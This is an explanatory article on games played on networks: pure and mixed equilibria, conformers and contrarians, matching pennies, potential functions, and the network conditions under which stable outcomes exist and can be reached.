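# Games on networks: how the pattern of interaction decides whether a stable outcome exists and whether agents reach it

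## What is a game on a network, and what counts as a stable outcome?

A game on a network is a mathematical model of many decision-makers, each of whom affects only some of the others. Each decision-maker, or agent, occupies one node of a network and chooses an action. An agent's payoff, which measures how well it does, depends on its own action and the actions of its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. Economists use these games to study the spread of technologies and habits, and computer scientists use them to study voting in legislatures and machines that share out work. In most of these settings, the first question is whether an equilibrium exists, meaning a combination of actions in which no agent wants to change its own action.

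Three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each save their documents in format A or format B. Ben exchanges files with Ana and Chloe, who don't exchange files with each other, so the network is a line with Ben in the middle. Each colleague gains a point for every neighbour who uses the same format and loses a point for every neighbour who uses the other. If all three use A, Ben's payoff is 2, Ana's and Chloe's are 1 each, and anyone who switched alone would do worse. An action is a best response if it gives an agent the highest payoff possible while the others' actions stay fixed. A pure equilibrium is a combination of definite actions in which every agent plays a best response. In this game, it is a pure equilibrium for all three to use A or for all three to use B.

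If Chloe privately prefers B, gaining an extra 2 points from using it and losing 2 from using A, she picks B whatever Ben does. Everyone using B is still a pure equilibrium, but so is a split in which Ana and Ben use A and Chloe uses B. Ana matches her only neighbour and Chloe has her favourite. Ben has one neighbour using A and one using B, so he earns zero either way. He has nothing to gain by switching, so the split meets the definition of an equilibrium. An equilibrium is strict if every agent has only one best response, and this one is not strict because Ben has two.

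### Graphical games and pairwise games

*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) gave the general definition. A graphical game consists of a network and, for each agent, a table of payoffs with one entry for every combination of actions that the agent and its neighbours can choose. Agents further away do not appear in the table, but they can still affect the agent indirectly, because a change in one agent's choice may change its neighbours' choices, and then those of their neighbours. The paper's examples include salespeople who compete with those in adjacent regions, employees who deal with their immediate supervisors, and computers that negotiate with nearby machines to balance load.

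The definition was introduced to keep payoff tables small. With 30 agents and two actions each, a full payoff table for one agent has 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion. If the agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours, the table has 2⁴, or 16. Any game can still be written in this format, because linking every agent to every other recovers the full tables. An agent's payoff can also depend on its neighbours' actions in any way. For instance, an agent might want to join a protest only if exactly one of its two neighbours joins.

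In a pairwise game, which is simpler, every link carries a two-agent game, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the games with its neighbours. Specialists call this a polymatrix game, and Irfan and Ortiz (2013), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, credit it to Janovskaja's *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games* (1968). *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) includes in its definition the condition that an agent must use the same action with every neighbour. Without this condition, each link would be a separate game and the network would not matter. A pairwise game cannot represent the choosy protester, because the value of matching one neighbour cannot depend on what another neighbour does. But it takes fewer numbers to describe. An agent with two actions and ten neighbours needs 40 numbers, compared with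 2,048 for its full local table.

### The two-action model

Much of the theory concerns agents with two actions, +1 and −1, which can stand for adopting a product or refusing it, or for voting yes or no. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, give agent i the payoff

uᵢ = hᵢxᵢ + xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the agent's action, hᵢ is its private bias, and wᵢⱼ is the influence weight of agent j on agent i. A positive bias pulls the agent towards +1 and a negative one towards −1. A positive weight means that i gains from matching j, and a negative weight means that i gains from differing from j. Influence may run one way only, or i may gain from matching j while j gains from differing from i. The network is mutual if wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ for every pair of agents. The three colleagues form a mutual network in which every link has weight 1. Ana and Ben have no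 bias, and Chloe's bias is −2 when A is coded as +1.

Playing +1 gives the agent a payoff of hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, and playing −1 gives the negative of that, so the advantage of +1 over −1 is 2(hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ). If the sum in brackets is positive, the only best response is +1, and if it is negative, the only best response is −1. If it is zero, both actions are best responses. Suppose an agent has a bias of 0.5, a friend with weight 2 and a rival with weight −1, and both of them play −1. The sum is 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, so the agent plays −1 like its friend, although its bias and its dislike of the rival both favour +1. Irfan and Ortiz express the same rule as a threshold, where the agent plays +1 when the total influence on it exceeds −hᵢ.

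A conformer is an agent whose weights are all positive or zero, and a contrarian is one whose weights are all negative or zero. With equal weights and no bias, a conformer joins the majority of its neighbours and a contrarian joins the minority. An agent with both positive and negative weights, such as the one with a friend and a rival, is neither.

Irfan and Ortiz proved that every pairwise game with two actions has exactly the same pure equilibria as some game that follows this formula. The weight of a link is the sum of the agent's two payoffs for matching minus the sum of its two payoffs for differing, all divided by four. Each neighbour's contribution to the bias is the sum of the agent's two payoffs from playing +1 minus the sum of its two payoffs from playing −1, all divided by four, and the bias is the total over all neighbours. If two agents earn 3 each for meeting at +1, 1 each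 for meeting at −1 and nothing for a mismatch, the weight is 1 and each neighbour contributes 0.5 to the bias. The translation drops a part of the payoff that the agent's own action cannot change, so it preserves which action each agent prefers but not how well off the agents are.

### Matching pennies

The smallest network without a pure equilibrium has two agents. One is a conformer with w₁₂ = +1, the other is a contrarian with w₂₁ = −1, and neither has a bias. The first earns x₁x₂ and the second earns −x₁x₂. This game is called matching pennies, after a children's game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Checking its four possible outcomes confirms that none is an equilibrium.

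| Conformer | Contrarian | Conformer's payoff | Contrarian's payoff | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Contrarian |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Conformer |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Contrarian |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Conformer |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the switch in the last row leads back to the first, so the two agents keep switching for ever. This still happens when the agents have biases, as long as both are below 1 in size, because each agent cares more about the other's choice than about its own preference. Once one agent's bias reaches 1, that agent can keep its favourite action whatever the other does. The other then adapts, and the result is a pure equilibrium.

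### Nash's theorem and mixed equilibria

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, allowed each agent to choose its action at random with fixed probabilities. In a mixed equilibrium, no agent can raise its average payoff by changing its own probabilities. A pure equilibrium is the special case in which every probability is zero or one. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one mixed equilibrium.

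The proof uses a rule that adjusts everyone's probabilities at once. For each agent, the rule adds weight to every action that would do better than the agent's present mix, in proportion to the advantage, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination of mixes unchanged. In that combination, at least one of the actions each agent uses does no better than the agent's mix, so the rule adds no weight to it. If the rule added weight to any other action, rescaling would shrink that first action's share. Its share stays the same, so no action gains weight, which means no agent can do better by changing its mix.

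As Kearns and colleagues point out, a graph changes only how we write a game down, so every graphical game has a Nash equilibrium. Agents may have to randomize to reach it, as in matching pennies, where both toss a fair coin. The remaining question is whether a pure equilibrium exists, and that does depend on who influences whom.

Game theorists disagree about whether a mixed equilibrium counts as a stable outcome. One objection is that the actions themselves never settle. After every round of matching pennies, one of the two agents would have done better with the other action. A more serious objection is that the agents have no reason to keep their equilibrium mix. Nash showed that an equilibrium mix uses only actions that are each optimal, so a conformer whose opponent plays +1 and −1 with equal probability earns zero on average from +1, from −1 and from any mixture of them. Yet if the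 conformer drifts to playing +1 six times in ten, the contrarian's best response is to play −1 every time, and the conformer then does best by switching to −1 as well.

Results on learning strengthen the objection. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) studied "follow the regularized leader", a large family of learning rules under which agents gradually shift towards the actions that have done best so far. They proved that only strict equilibria, which are always pure, can both keep nearby play close and attract it. They also cite earlier work showing that in two-agent games where one agent's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, play circles a fully mixed equilibrium without converging to it.

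Defenders of mixed equilibria reinterpret the probabilities. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, set out several readings and find fault with each. One reading is that agents randomise on purpose, as poker players do when they bluff and tax authorities do when they audit. But a tax authority cares how often it audits and wants taxpayers to know the rate, whereas an agent in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent. Another reading is that the probabilities are the shares of a large population that take each action. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats a population with fixed shares and an individual who randomises by an unchanging distribution as equivalent kinds of steady state. The population reading suits a network only if each node represents a whole population, which is hard to picture when a node is a particular senator or machine. A third reading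 is that the probabilities are beliefs that the other agents hold about someone who in fact picks one definite action. The beliefs are then steady, but they predict little about what anyone will do.

John Harsanyi's 1973 "purification" argument is the most developed defence of mixed equilibria. Suppose each agent in matching pennies has a tiny bias that varies from day to day, is as often positive as negative, and is invisible to the other agent. Each agent expects the other to play +1 half the time, so its own bias decides its choice, and it almost always has a single best action. To an outsider, both seem to toss coins. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* states the general result that mixed equilibria closely approximate pure ones in games with a little private information. Osborne and Rubinstein reply that behaviour that depends on such small biases is fragile, and that people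 who apply the idea rarely name the hidden factors or show that they could produce the required probabilities.

The learning results also do not rule out every mixed equilibrium as a prediction. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) require only that play starting near an equilibrium stay near it, not that it converge. Some mixed equilibria meet this weaker condition, and agents who adjust in small enough steps can then get arbitrarily close to them. These equilibria are reasonable forecasts of long-run frequencies, but they still give no agent a definite action that it is content to keep. For choices such as adopting a technology or holding an opinion, one wants to predict a definite action, and Vanelli and colleagues say that considering only pure equilibria is standard in the study of conformers and contrarians on networks.

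### Existence, reachability and staying put

A pure equilibrium can exist even if agents cannot reach it from every starting point, or may leave it after arriving. Vanelli and colleagues study both possibilities using best-response dynamics, in which one agent at a time switches to a best response. A set of outcomes is globally reachable if some path of such switches leads to it from every starting point, and invariant if no such path leads out of it. The results can differ if all agents revise at the same time.

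A network of four agents can have a pure equilibrium that the agents never reach from some starting points. Two of the agents are friends who want only to match each other. The other two are the conformer and the contrarian from matching pennies, but the conformer now also has a bias of +1 and wants to match one of the friends, with weight 1. If both friends play +1, the bias and the friend together outweigh the contrarian's influence, so the conformer stays at +1, the contrarian settles at −1, and the network is in a pure equilibrium. If both friends play −1, the friend's influence cancels the bias. Neither friend has a reason to move, so the conformer and contrarian keep switching forever, as they do in matching pennies. Vanelli and colleagues give an eight-agent example in which seven agents have only positive links among themselves. All seven agree in both of its pure equilibria, but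 if three of them start out opposed to three others, the split can persist forever.

Agents may leave an equilibrium if one of them is indifferent between actions. In the split outcome among the three colleagues, Ben was indifferent. If he switches to B, Ana will follow him, and with everyone on B no one will go back. A single outcome is invariant, meaning that agents never leave it once they reach it, exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. In a two-agent example from Vanelli and colleagues, one agent copies another who has no bias and no one to match. The two are always at most one switch away from agreement, but no agreement lasts, because the second agent can change its action at any time and the first will follow. *Agentic Markets* (2025) gives examples in which learning agents also keep cycling in games whose pure equilibria leave someone indifferent.

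How much the process of reaching an equilibrium matters depends partly on what one can observe. Irfan and Ortiz choose to ignore the process and predict from the equilibria alone. They cite the US Senate's 74 to 26 vote for the Budget Control Act in August 2011, where nobody could reconstruct how the agreement came about, even from intense press coverage. They add that models of the process often rule out negative influence to stay tractable. By contrast, So and Ma argue that an equilibrium has no practical relevance if agents cannot find it. The four-agent network shows the risk of predicting from equilibria alone. It has exactly one pure equilibrium, so a forecaster using this approach would predict that outcome even when both friends start at −1 and the agents can never reach it.

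## Can the same agents have a stable outcome on one network and none on another?

Changing the links can create or remove a pure equilibrium even when the agents' preferences stay the same. Take four agents, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, who each choose +1 or −1 and have no bias toward either. Agents *a*, *b* and *d* are conformers and *c* is a contrarian. Every link runs both ways and counts equally. A conformer earns 1 for each neighbour it matches and loses 1 for each it doesn't, and the contrarian earns the reverse. Adding links one at a time gives these results.

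| Links | Pure equilibria | Strict? |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 outcomes | No, everyone is indifferent |
| *c–a* | None | |
| *c–a*, *b–d* | None | |
| *c–a*, *b–d*, *a–d* | 2 | No, *a* is indifferent |
| *c–a*, *b–d*, *a–d*, *a–b* | 2 | Yes |

With no links, every payoff is zero and nobody can gain by switching. The link *c–a* sets up matching pennies between a conformer and a contrarian who have no other neighbours, so one of them can always gain by switching, whatever *b* and *d* do. Linking *b* and *d* gives those two a reason to agree but doesn't change the game between *a* and *c*. A pair like this rules out an equilibrium for the whole network, however large. In *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026) prove a more general version in which the pair can also have stubborn neighbours, who never change their actions. If each agent's stubborn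 neighbours are spread equally over the available actions, their effects cancel and there is still no equilibrium.

The link *a–d* helps because it gives *a* a second neighbour. Suppose *a*, *b* and *d* play +1 and *c* plays −1. Then *c* differs from its only neighbour, and *b* and *d* match all of theirs. Agent *a* has one neighbour on each action, so it earns zero whichever it plays and has no reason to switch. The only other equilibrium reverses every action. Neither is secure, because best responses alone can move the agents from one to the other. Agent *a* can switch to −1 without changing its payoff, which leaves *d* with one neighbour on each action, so *d* can switch too. Then *b* follows *d*, and *c* moves to +1.

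When *a* and *b* are linked, *a* has two conformers and one contrarian as neighbors. It earns 1 by matching the conformers and −1 by switching. Both equilibria are now strict, so no agent leaves either one.

The existence of an equilibrium is therefore not monotone in the number of links, and the same is true on average in some games with random preferences. Further links can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose a second contrarian, *e*, has no links and then gains one to *a*. On the three-link network, this removes the equilibrium, because *c* and *e* both want to differ from *a*, and *d* alone cannot outweigh them. On the four-link network, *b* and *d* balance the two contrarians, so the equilibrium survives, although *a* is again indifferent.

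Whether a stable outcome exists depends on whom each link joins. Cao, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions*, study this model as a "fashion game" between people who wear what is popular and people who avoid it. They point out that two agents of the same type want the same thing from their link, either to match or to differ, whereas a conformer and a contrarian want opposite things. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, prove that an equilibrium exists if no link joins a conformer to a contrarian, or if at least half of each conformer's neighbours are conformers. In the second case, all the conformers can play the same action whatever the contrarians do. In the four-agent example, none of *a*'s neighbours are conformers at first, but half are after the link to *d*, and two out of three are after the link to *b*.

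Deleting links between conformers can instead remove every equilibrium. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) compares three networks of one contrarian, agent 1, and five conformers, agents 2 to 6. The first network has an equilibrium in which all the conformers agree and the contrarian opposes them. Deleting the link between agents 2 and 6 means that less than half of the influence on agent 6 comes from other conformers, so the conformers are no longer what the paper calls a cohesive set. An equilibrium still exists, but agent 6 now sides with the contrarian against the other four conformers. Deleting the link between agents 2 and 3 as well leaves the network with no equilibrium.

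### Where the conformers and contrarians sit

Whether a stable outcome exists can depend on where each type sits, even when the shape of the network stays the same. Suppose every link joins a conformer to a contrarian. In a two-action equilibrium, each conformer matches at least half of its neighbours and each contrarian matches at most half. Counting from the conformers' ends shows that at least half of all links are matched, and counting from the contrarians' ends shows that at most half are. Exactly half must therefore be matched, which requires every agent to match exactly half of its neighbours. No such equilibrium exists if any agent has an odd number of neighbours.

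Two conformers and two contrarians who alternate around a ring pass this test, since each has two neighbours. They have an equilibrium in which one agent of each type plays +1 and the other plays −1, and everyone is indifferent. Cutting any link turns the ring into a line whose end agents have only one neighbour each, and no equilibrium exists on that line.

Pei and colleagues extend the counting argument to more actions. With three actions, an equilibrium on the alternating ring would require each agent's two neighbours to divide equally among all three, which is impossible, so the ring has no equilibrium in this case either. If the two conformers sit side by side instead, there is an equilibrium in which they agree on an action and the two contrarians take one each of the remaining actions. In general, with three or more actions on a ring or a line, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when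 every conformer has at least one neighbour who is a conformer or a stubborn agent.

### The same game on every link

In these examples, the network matters partly because it determines which types meet. Davis, Goldman and colleagues (2011), in *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks*, remove this factor by making all agents identical. They study pairwise games in which every linked pair plays the same two-agent game. The game is symmetric, meaning both agents have the same actions and would receive each other's payoffs if they swapped actions. Any difference between two networks then comes only from their links.

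The first example is rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie. Two agents joined by a single link have no pure equilibrium. The only best response to an action is the action that beats it, and no two actions beat each other, so at least one agent always wants to switch.

On a triangle, where three agents all play each other, the game has a pure equilibrium in which one agent plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins once and loses once. The table shows the payoff to the agent playing rock from each action it could take, given that its neighbours play paper and scissors. The last column shows the payoffs when each loss subtracts 1.

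| Action | Against paper | Against scissors | Total if a loss pays 0 | Total if a loss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Loses | Wins | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | Ties | Loses | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | Wins | Ties | 1 | 1 |

In the original game, the agent playing rock has no reason to switch, because no other action earns more. But scissors earns the same, so the equilibrium is weak. If that agent switches to scissors, the agent playing paper loses to both neighbours and does best by switching to rock.

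If a loss is worth −1 instead of 0, the equilibrium disappears. The agent playing rock can switch to scissors, which keeps its one win and turns its loss into a tie, which is now worth more. Any negative payoff for a loss has the same effect. No other outcome on the triangle is an equilibrium either. If all three agents play the same action, any of them can switch and beat both others. If two agents play rock and the third plays paper, either rock player does better with paper. If two play rock and the third plays scissors, the third does better with paper. By symmetry, this covers every case. Rock-paper-scissors therefore has a pure equilibrium on the triangle only because a loss and a tie have the same payoff in the original game.

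### What carries over from one link to many

Davis and colleagues then ask what a pure equilibrium of the two-agent game implies about a larger network. The answer depends on whether the network is bipartite, meaning that its agents can be split into two groups so that every link joins agents in different groups. All lines and trees are bipartite, and so are rings with an even number of agents. A network that contains a ring with an odd number of agents, such as a triangle, is not bipartite.

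On a bipartite network, any pure equilibrium of the two-agent game gives a pure equilibrium of the network game. Suppose one agent plays *s* and the other plays *t* in the two-agent equilibrium. Let everyone on the left side of the network play *s* and everyone on the right play *t*. If an agent on the left has five neighbours, they all play *t*, so each of its actions earns five times what it would earn against a single *t*. Multiplying every payoff by five doesn't change which action is best, so *s* is still a best response. The same reasoning applies to agents on the right.

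If *s* and *t* are the same action, the argument works on any network, because everyone can play that action. A network can lack a stable outcome only if the agents play different actions in every stable outcome of the two-agent game. On a ring with an odd number of agents, for example, they cannot alternate between two actions all the way around.

Davis and colleagues use this to build, for every network that is not bipartite, a game that has a pure equilibrium on a single link but none on that network. A smaller version of their construction works on the triangle. Each agent chooses a colour, red or blue, and a hand, rock, paper or scissors. Neighbours with different colours earn 1 each, while neighbours with the same colour play rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 0.9 and a loss or tie earns nothing. On a single link, any outcome with different colours is an equilibrium, because 1 is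 the highest payoff available. The triangle has no pure equilibrium, because at least two agents must share a colour. If exactly two do, each earns 1 from the third agent whatever its hand, and they play rock-paper-scissors against each other, so at least one of them is not winning and could earn more by changing its hand. If all three share a colour, nobody can earn more than 1.8, and any agent could earn 2 by changing colour.

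The original construction gives each colour a longer cycle of hands, with one more hand than the network has agents. Without the colours, the same cycle gives a game with no pure equilibrium on a single link or on the chosen network. Each hand beats exactly one other, and there are too few agents to play every hand, so at least one agent must be playing a hand that beats only an unused one. That agent earns nothing and would gain by switching to a hand that beats a neighbour's.

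Knowing whether the two-agent game has a pure equilibrium therefore doesn't tell us whether a non-bipartite network has one. If the two-agent game has a pure equilibrium, every bipartite network has one too, and a bipartite network may still have one if the two-agent game doesn't.

### How a mixed equilibrium becomes a pure one

Every symmetric two-agent game has a pure equilibrium on some larger network, even if it has none with two agents. Davis and colleagues prove this by replacing the probabilities of a mixed equilibrium with numbers of agents. They start from Nash's result that a symmetric game has a mixed equilibrium in which both agents use the same probabilities. With two agents and whole-number payoffs, these probabilities can be fractions with a common denominator *n*. The network is complete bipartite, with *n* agents on each side and a link from every agent on one side to every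 agent on the other. If the mixed equilibrium assigns probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three actions, then *n* is 6, and on each side three agents play the first action, two play the second and one plays the third.

Each agent then has six neighbours whose actions occur in exactly the equilibrium proportions, so its total payoff from any action is six times that action's average payoff against the mixed equilibrium. Every action played in the mixed equilibrium is a best response to it, so every agent is playing a best response without randomising.

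For rock-paper-scissors, the probabilities are one third each, so six agents are enough. Each side has one agent playing rock, one playing paper and one playing scissors. Whatever an agent plays, it wins once, loses once and ties once, so it cannot gain by switching. This remains true when a loss has a payoff of −1, so this network has a pure equilibrium under the payoffs that leave the triangle without one. The argument also works on networks that are not bipartite, such as three groups of *n* agents with everyone linked to all members of the other two groups.

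This construction makes the population reading of mixed equilibria concrete. It also has their main weakness, because every agent is indifferent among the actions in the mix. If one rock player switches to paper, it loses nothing, but the agents on the other side now face two papers and one scissors, so all of them do best by playing scissors. Davis and colleagues leave open whether mixed equilibria of the two-agent game correspond to pure equilibria on networks in general.

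### Why two actions are different

The triangle cannot create or destroy pure equilibria in this way if the symmetric game has only two actions. On a single link, such a game always has a pure equilibrium. If either action is a best response to itself, both agents can play it. If neither is, each action is the best response to the other, and the agents can play one each. On a larger network, both ends of every link have the same influence weight because the game is symmetric, so the network is mutual. Vanelli and colleagues prove that every two-action game on a mutual network has a pure equilibrium.

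Even with only two actions, a stable outcome may not exist if agents can weigh their neighbours differently. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, considers two-action games of strategic substitutes, in which an action never becomes more attractive when more neighbours choose it. Contrarians are the simplest case. Neary proves that every such game on a given network has a pure equilibrium if and only if the network is bipartite.

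In the proof for bipartite networks, the two actions swap names for every agent on one side. Each link then connects an agent whose actions were renamed to one whose actions were not, so agents who wanted to differ from their neighbors now want to match them. A game in which everyone wants to match always has a pure equilibrium, and undoing the renaming turns that equilibrium into one for the original game.

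A network that is not bipartite contains a ring with an odd number of agents. Neary constructs payoffs under which each agent on the ring always wants to differ from the one before it, whatever its other neighbours do, and everyone off the ring has a fixed favourite action. In a pure equilibrium, actions would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of agents. Whether three contrarians on a triangle have a pure equilibrium depends on how much weight they give each neighbour. If each cares equally about both neighbours, two can play +1 and one −1, and nobody gains by switching. If each cares only about the agent before it, there is no pure equilibrium.

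## Which networks always have a stable outcome?

In the two-action model, a network always has a pure equilibrium if it meets any one of four conditions. The first is that the two agents in every pair influence each other equally. The second is that no influence is negative. The third is that the agents split into two camps, with only positive influence inside each camp and only negative influence between them. The fourth is that influence never runs in a loop. This holds whatever the agents' biases, or private preferences, are. Each condition has a short proof that also gives a way to find an equilibrium.

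### Mutual influence

For mutual networks, where wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, the proof uses a potential function, which is a single number for the whole network. Whenever one agent changes its action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in *Potential Games* (1996). In the two-action model, the function is

Φ(x) = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢxᵢ

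The first sum counts every link twice, once from each end, and the half corrects for this. To see why Φ works, collect the terms that contain agent i's action:

xᵢ(hᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + ½ Σⱼ wⱼᵢxⱼ)

On a mutual network the two half-sums are equal, so this expression becomes xᵢ(hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ), which is agent i's payoff. The rest of Φ does not depend on xᵢ. A switch by i therefore changes Φ and i's payoff by the same amount, so any switch that improves i's payoff raises Φ.

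Each improving switch raises the potential, so a run of improving switches never returns to an earlier outcome. Since n agents with two actions each have only 2ⁿ outcomes, the run must end. It can end only where no agent can gain by switching, which is a pure equilibrium. An outcome with the highest potential is always a pure equilibrium.

For the three colleagues who choose between formats A and B, the potential is 0 when everyone uses A. Chloe, who prefers B, gains 2 by switching, which raises the potential to 2. Ben is now indifferent, so the potential stays at 2 if he also switches. Ana then gains 2 by switching, and the potential reaches its maximum of 4 with everyone using B.

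The potential differs from the agents' total payoff because it counts each link once, whereas the total payoff counts each link twice, once for each agent it connects. Suppose two agents want to match with weight 1, but one has a bias of 1.5 and the other a bias of −1.5. The potential is highest, at 2, when each plays the action its bias favours, and their payoffs then add up to 1. If they matched, their payoffs would add up to 2, but the agent playing against its bias would gain by switching.

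Vanelli and colleagues prove that the game has an exact potential only if the network is mutual. If two agents i and j have unequal weights wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ, a cycle of four switches rules out an exact potential. Both agents start at −1, and everyone else's action stays fixed. First i switches to +1, then j does, then i switches back, and finally j switches back. An exact potential would return to its starting value, so the switching agents' four changes in payoff would have to sum to zero. Instead they sum to 4(wⱼᵢ − wᵢⱼ), which is not zero. In matching pennies, the sum is 8 when the cycle runs in one direction, because each switch gains 2 for the agent who switches.

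### Three contrarians on a triangle

Three contrarians who all influence each other equally have an equilibrium even though at least two of them must match, and the potential shows why. With a weight of −1 on every link and no biases, it is

Φ = −(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)

The table gives its value for all eight outcomes. A link between contrarians is satisfied if its two ends differ.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Potential | Unsatisfied links | Equilibrium? |
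|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 3 | No |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 3 | No |

When all three agents agree, each earns −2. Any one of them could switch and earn 2, a gain of 4, which equals the rise in potential from −3 to 1. In the other six outcomes, the odd one out earns 2 and the two who match earn 0. Either of those two could switch and still earn 0, so none of the six equilibria is strict.

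The agents can therefore drift from one equilibrium to another. If agent 1 switches in the outcome (+1, +1, −1), agent 2 becomes the odd one out. But the agents never return to full agreement, because the switch that leads there would lower the odd one out's payoff by 4. Vanelli and colleagues prove that every mutual network has a set of equilibria like this. By playing best responses, the agents can reach the set from any starting point, and they never leave it. The set always includes the outcomes with the highest potential.

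Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013), in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, prove that a game in which everyone is a contrarian has a pure equilibrium on every finite network whose links all run both ways and count equally. Their agents choose among two or more colours and earn 1 for each neighbour with a different colour. The potential is the number of links between agents with different colours. Each improving switch raises it by at least one, and it cannot exceed the total number of links, so switching must stop at a pure equilibrium. Published statements about contrarians can still seem to conflict. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) treats existence as already proved for all-contrarian games, while Vanelli and colleagues write in their introduction that networks of contrarians are sure to have pure equilibria only in special cases that depend on the network.

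Contrarians always have a pure equilibrium if any two agents influence each other equally. They may have none if influence runs only one way, as when three contrarians on a triangle each care only about the agent before them. They may also have none if influence runs both ways but unequally. If each of the three gives a weight of −2 to the agent before it and −1 to the agent after it, the larger weight always decides its choice, so there is still no pure equilibrium.

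### Unequal influence that rescaling can fix

Mutual influence is a demanding condition, but some networks with unequal weights are mutual in disguise. If we multiply everything in an agent's payoff by the same positive number, its best responses stay the same. So if there are positive numbers pᵢ for which

pᵢwᵢⱼ = pⱼwⱼᵢ for every pair of agents,

the rescaled game is mutual and has the same equilibria as the original. Its potential rises by pᵢ times agent i's gain whenever i makes an improving switch. Game theorists call this a weighted potential.

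Suppose links run both ways and each agent cares about the share of its neighbours it matches, not the number. If an agent with two neighbours is linked to one with ten, the first puts a weight of ½ on the second, and the second puts a weight of ⅒ on the first. Multiplying each agent's payoff by its number of neighbours makes every weight 1. Rescaling also works if the weight of j on i is i's openness to influence multiplied by j's prominence, with both positive. The multiplier pᵢ is then i's prominence divided by its openness.

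*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) gives an exact test for whether multiplying each agent's payoff by some positive number can make a network mutual, so that the two weights on every link are equal. First, the two weights on every link must have the same sign, which rules out links that run only one way. Second, the product of the weights around any loop of three or more agents must be the same in both directions. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 2 on agent 2, agent 2 has a weight of 3 on agent 3, and the weight in return is 1 on both links. Agent 1's weight on agent 3 must then be six times agent 3's weight on agent 1. If those weights are 6 and 1, multiplying the payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3 by 1, 2 and 6 makes the network mutual. If both are 1, no multipliers work. A tree has no such loops, so the first condition is enough.

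Bayer and colleagues study agents who choose amounts, such as how much of a public good to produce. They rescale the units of each agent's action rather than its payoff, but arrive at the same test. *Generalized potential games* (2019) gives the matching result that a game with smooth payoffs has a weighted potential exactly when rescaling can make its matrix of interactions symmetric.

If influence is only nearly mutual, minimising a potential can still lead to an outcome in which no agent has much to gain by changing its behaviour alone. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to self-driving cars. Each car has its own target and speed and a penalty for being close to other cars, and two cars may give each other different weights. The potential uses the average of the two weights. When the cars follow the policies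 that minimise it, there is a bound on how much any car can gain by changing only its own policy. This bound grows with the length of the journey, the size of the closeness penalty and the mismatch between the weights. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the rescaling with the smallest bound.

The same argument applies to the two-action model. At the outcome where the averaged potential is highest, agent i can gain at most Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ| by switching. An agent with five neighbours and a mismatch of 0.1 on each link could gain at most 0.5. The bound is uninformative in matching pennies, where it is 2, the most either agent could ever gain.

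### Only positive influence

If no weight is negative, a pure equilibrium exists even when influence runs one way or is very unequal. One can be found by starting with everyone at +1 and letting agents who would gain by switching to −1 do so, one at a time. A switch to −1 never makes +1 more attractive to anyone else, because nobody gains from differing from a neighbour. An agent who has switched therefore never wants to switch back, so the process ends within n switches. The result is an equilibrium because no agent still at +1 would gain by switching either.

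Suppose +1 means staying on a social platform and −1 means leaving it.

| User | Bias | Influence weights | Sum when the user decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | −1 | None | −1 | Leaves |
| Eve | 0 | 2 on Dan, 1 on Gia | −2 + 1 = −1 | Leaves |
| Finn | 0 | 1 on Eve | −1 | Leaves |
| Gia | 2 | 1 on Finn | 2 − 1 = 1 | Stays |

Eve's choice depends on Gia's, Gia's on Finn's and Finn's on Eve's, so influence runs in a loop. The process still stops after three departures, because Gia's bias is strong enough that she stays on the platform without Finn.

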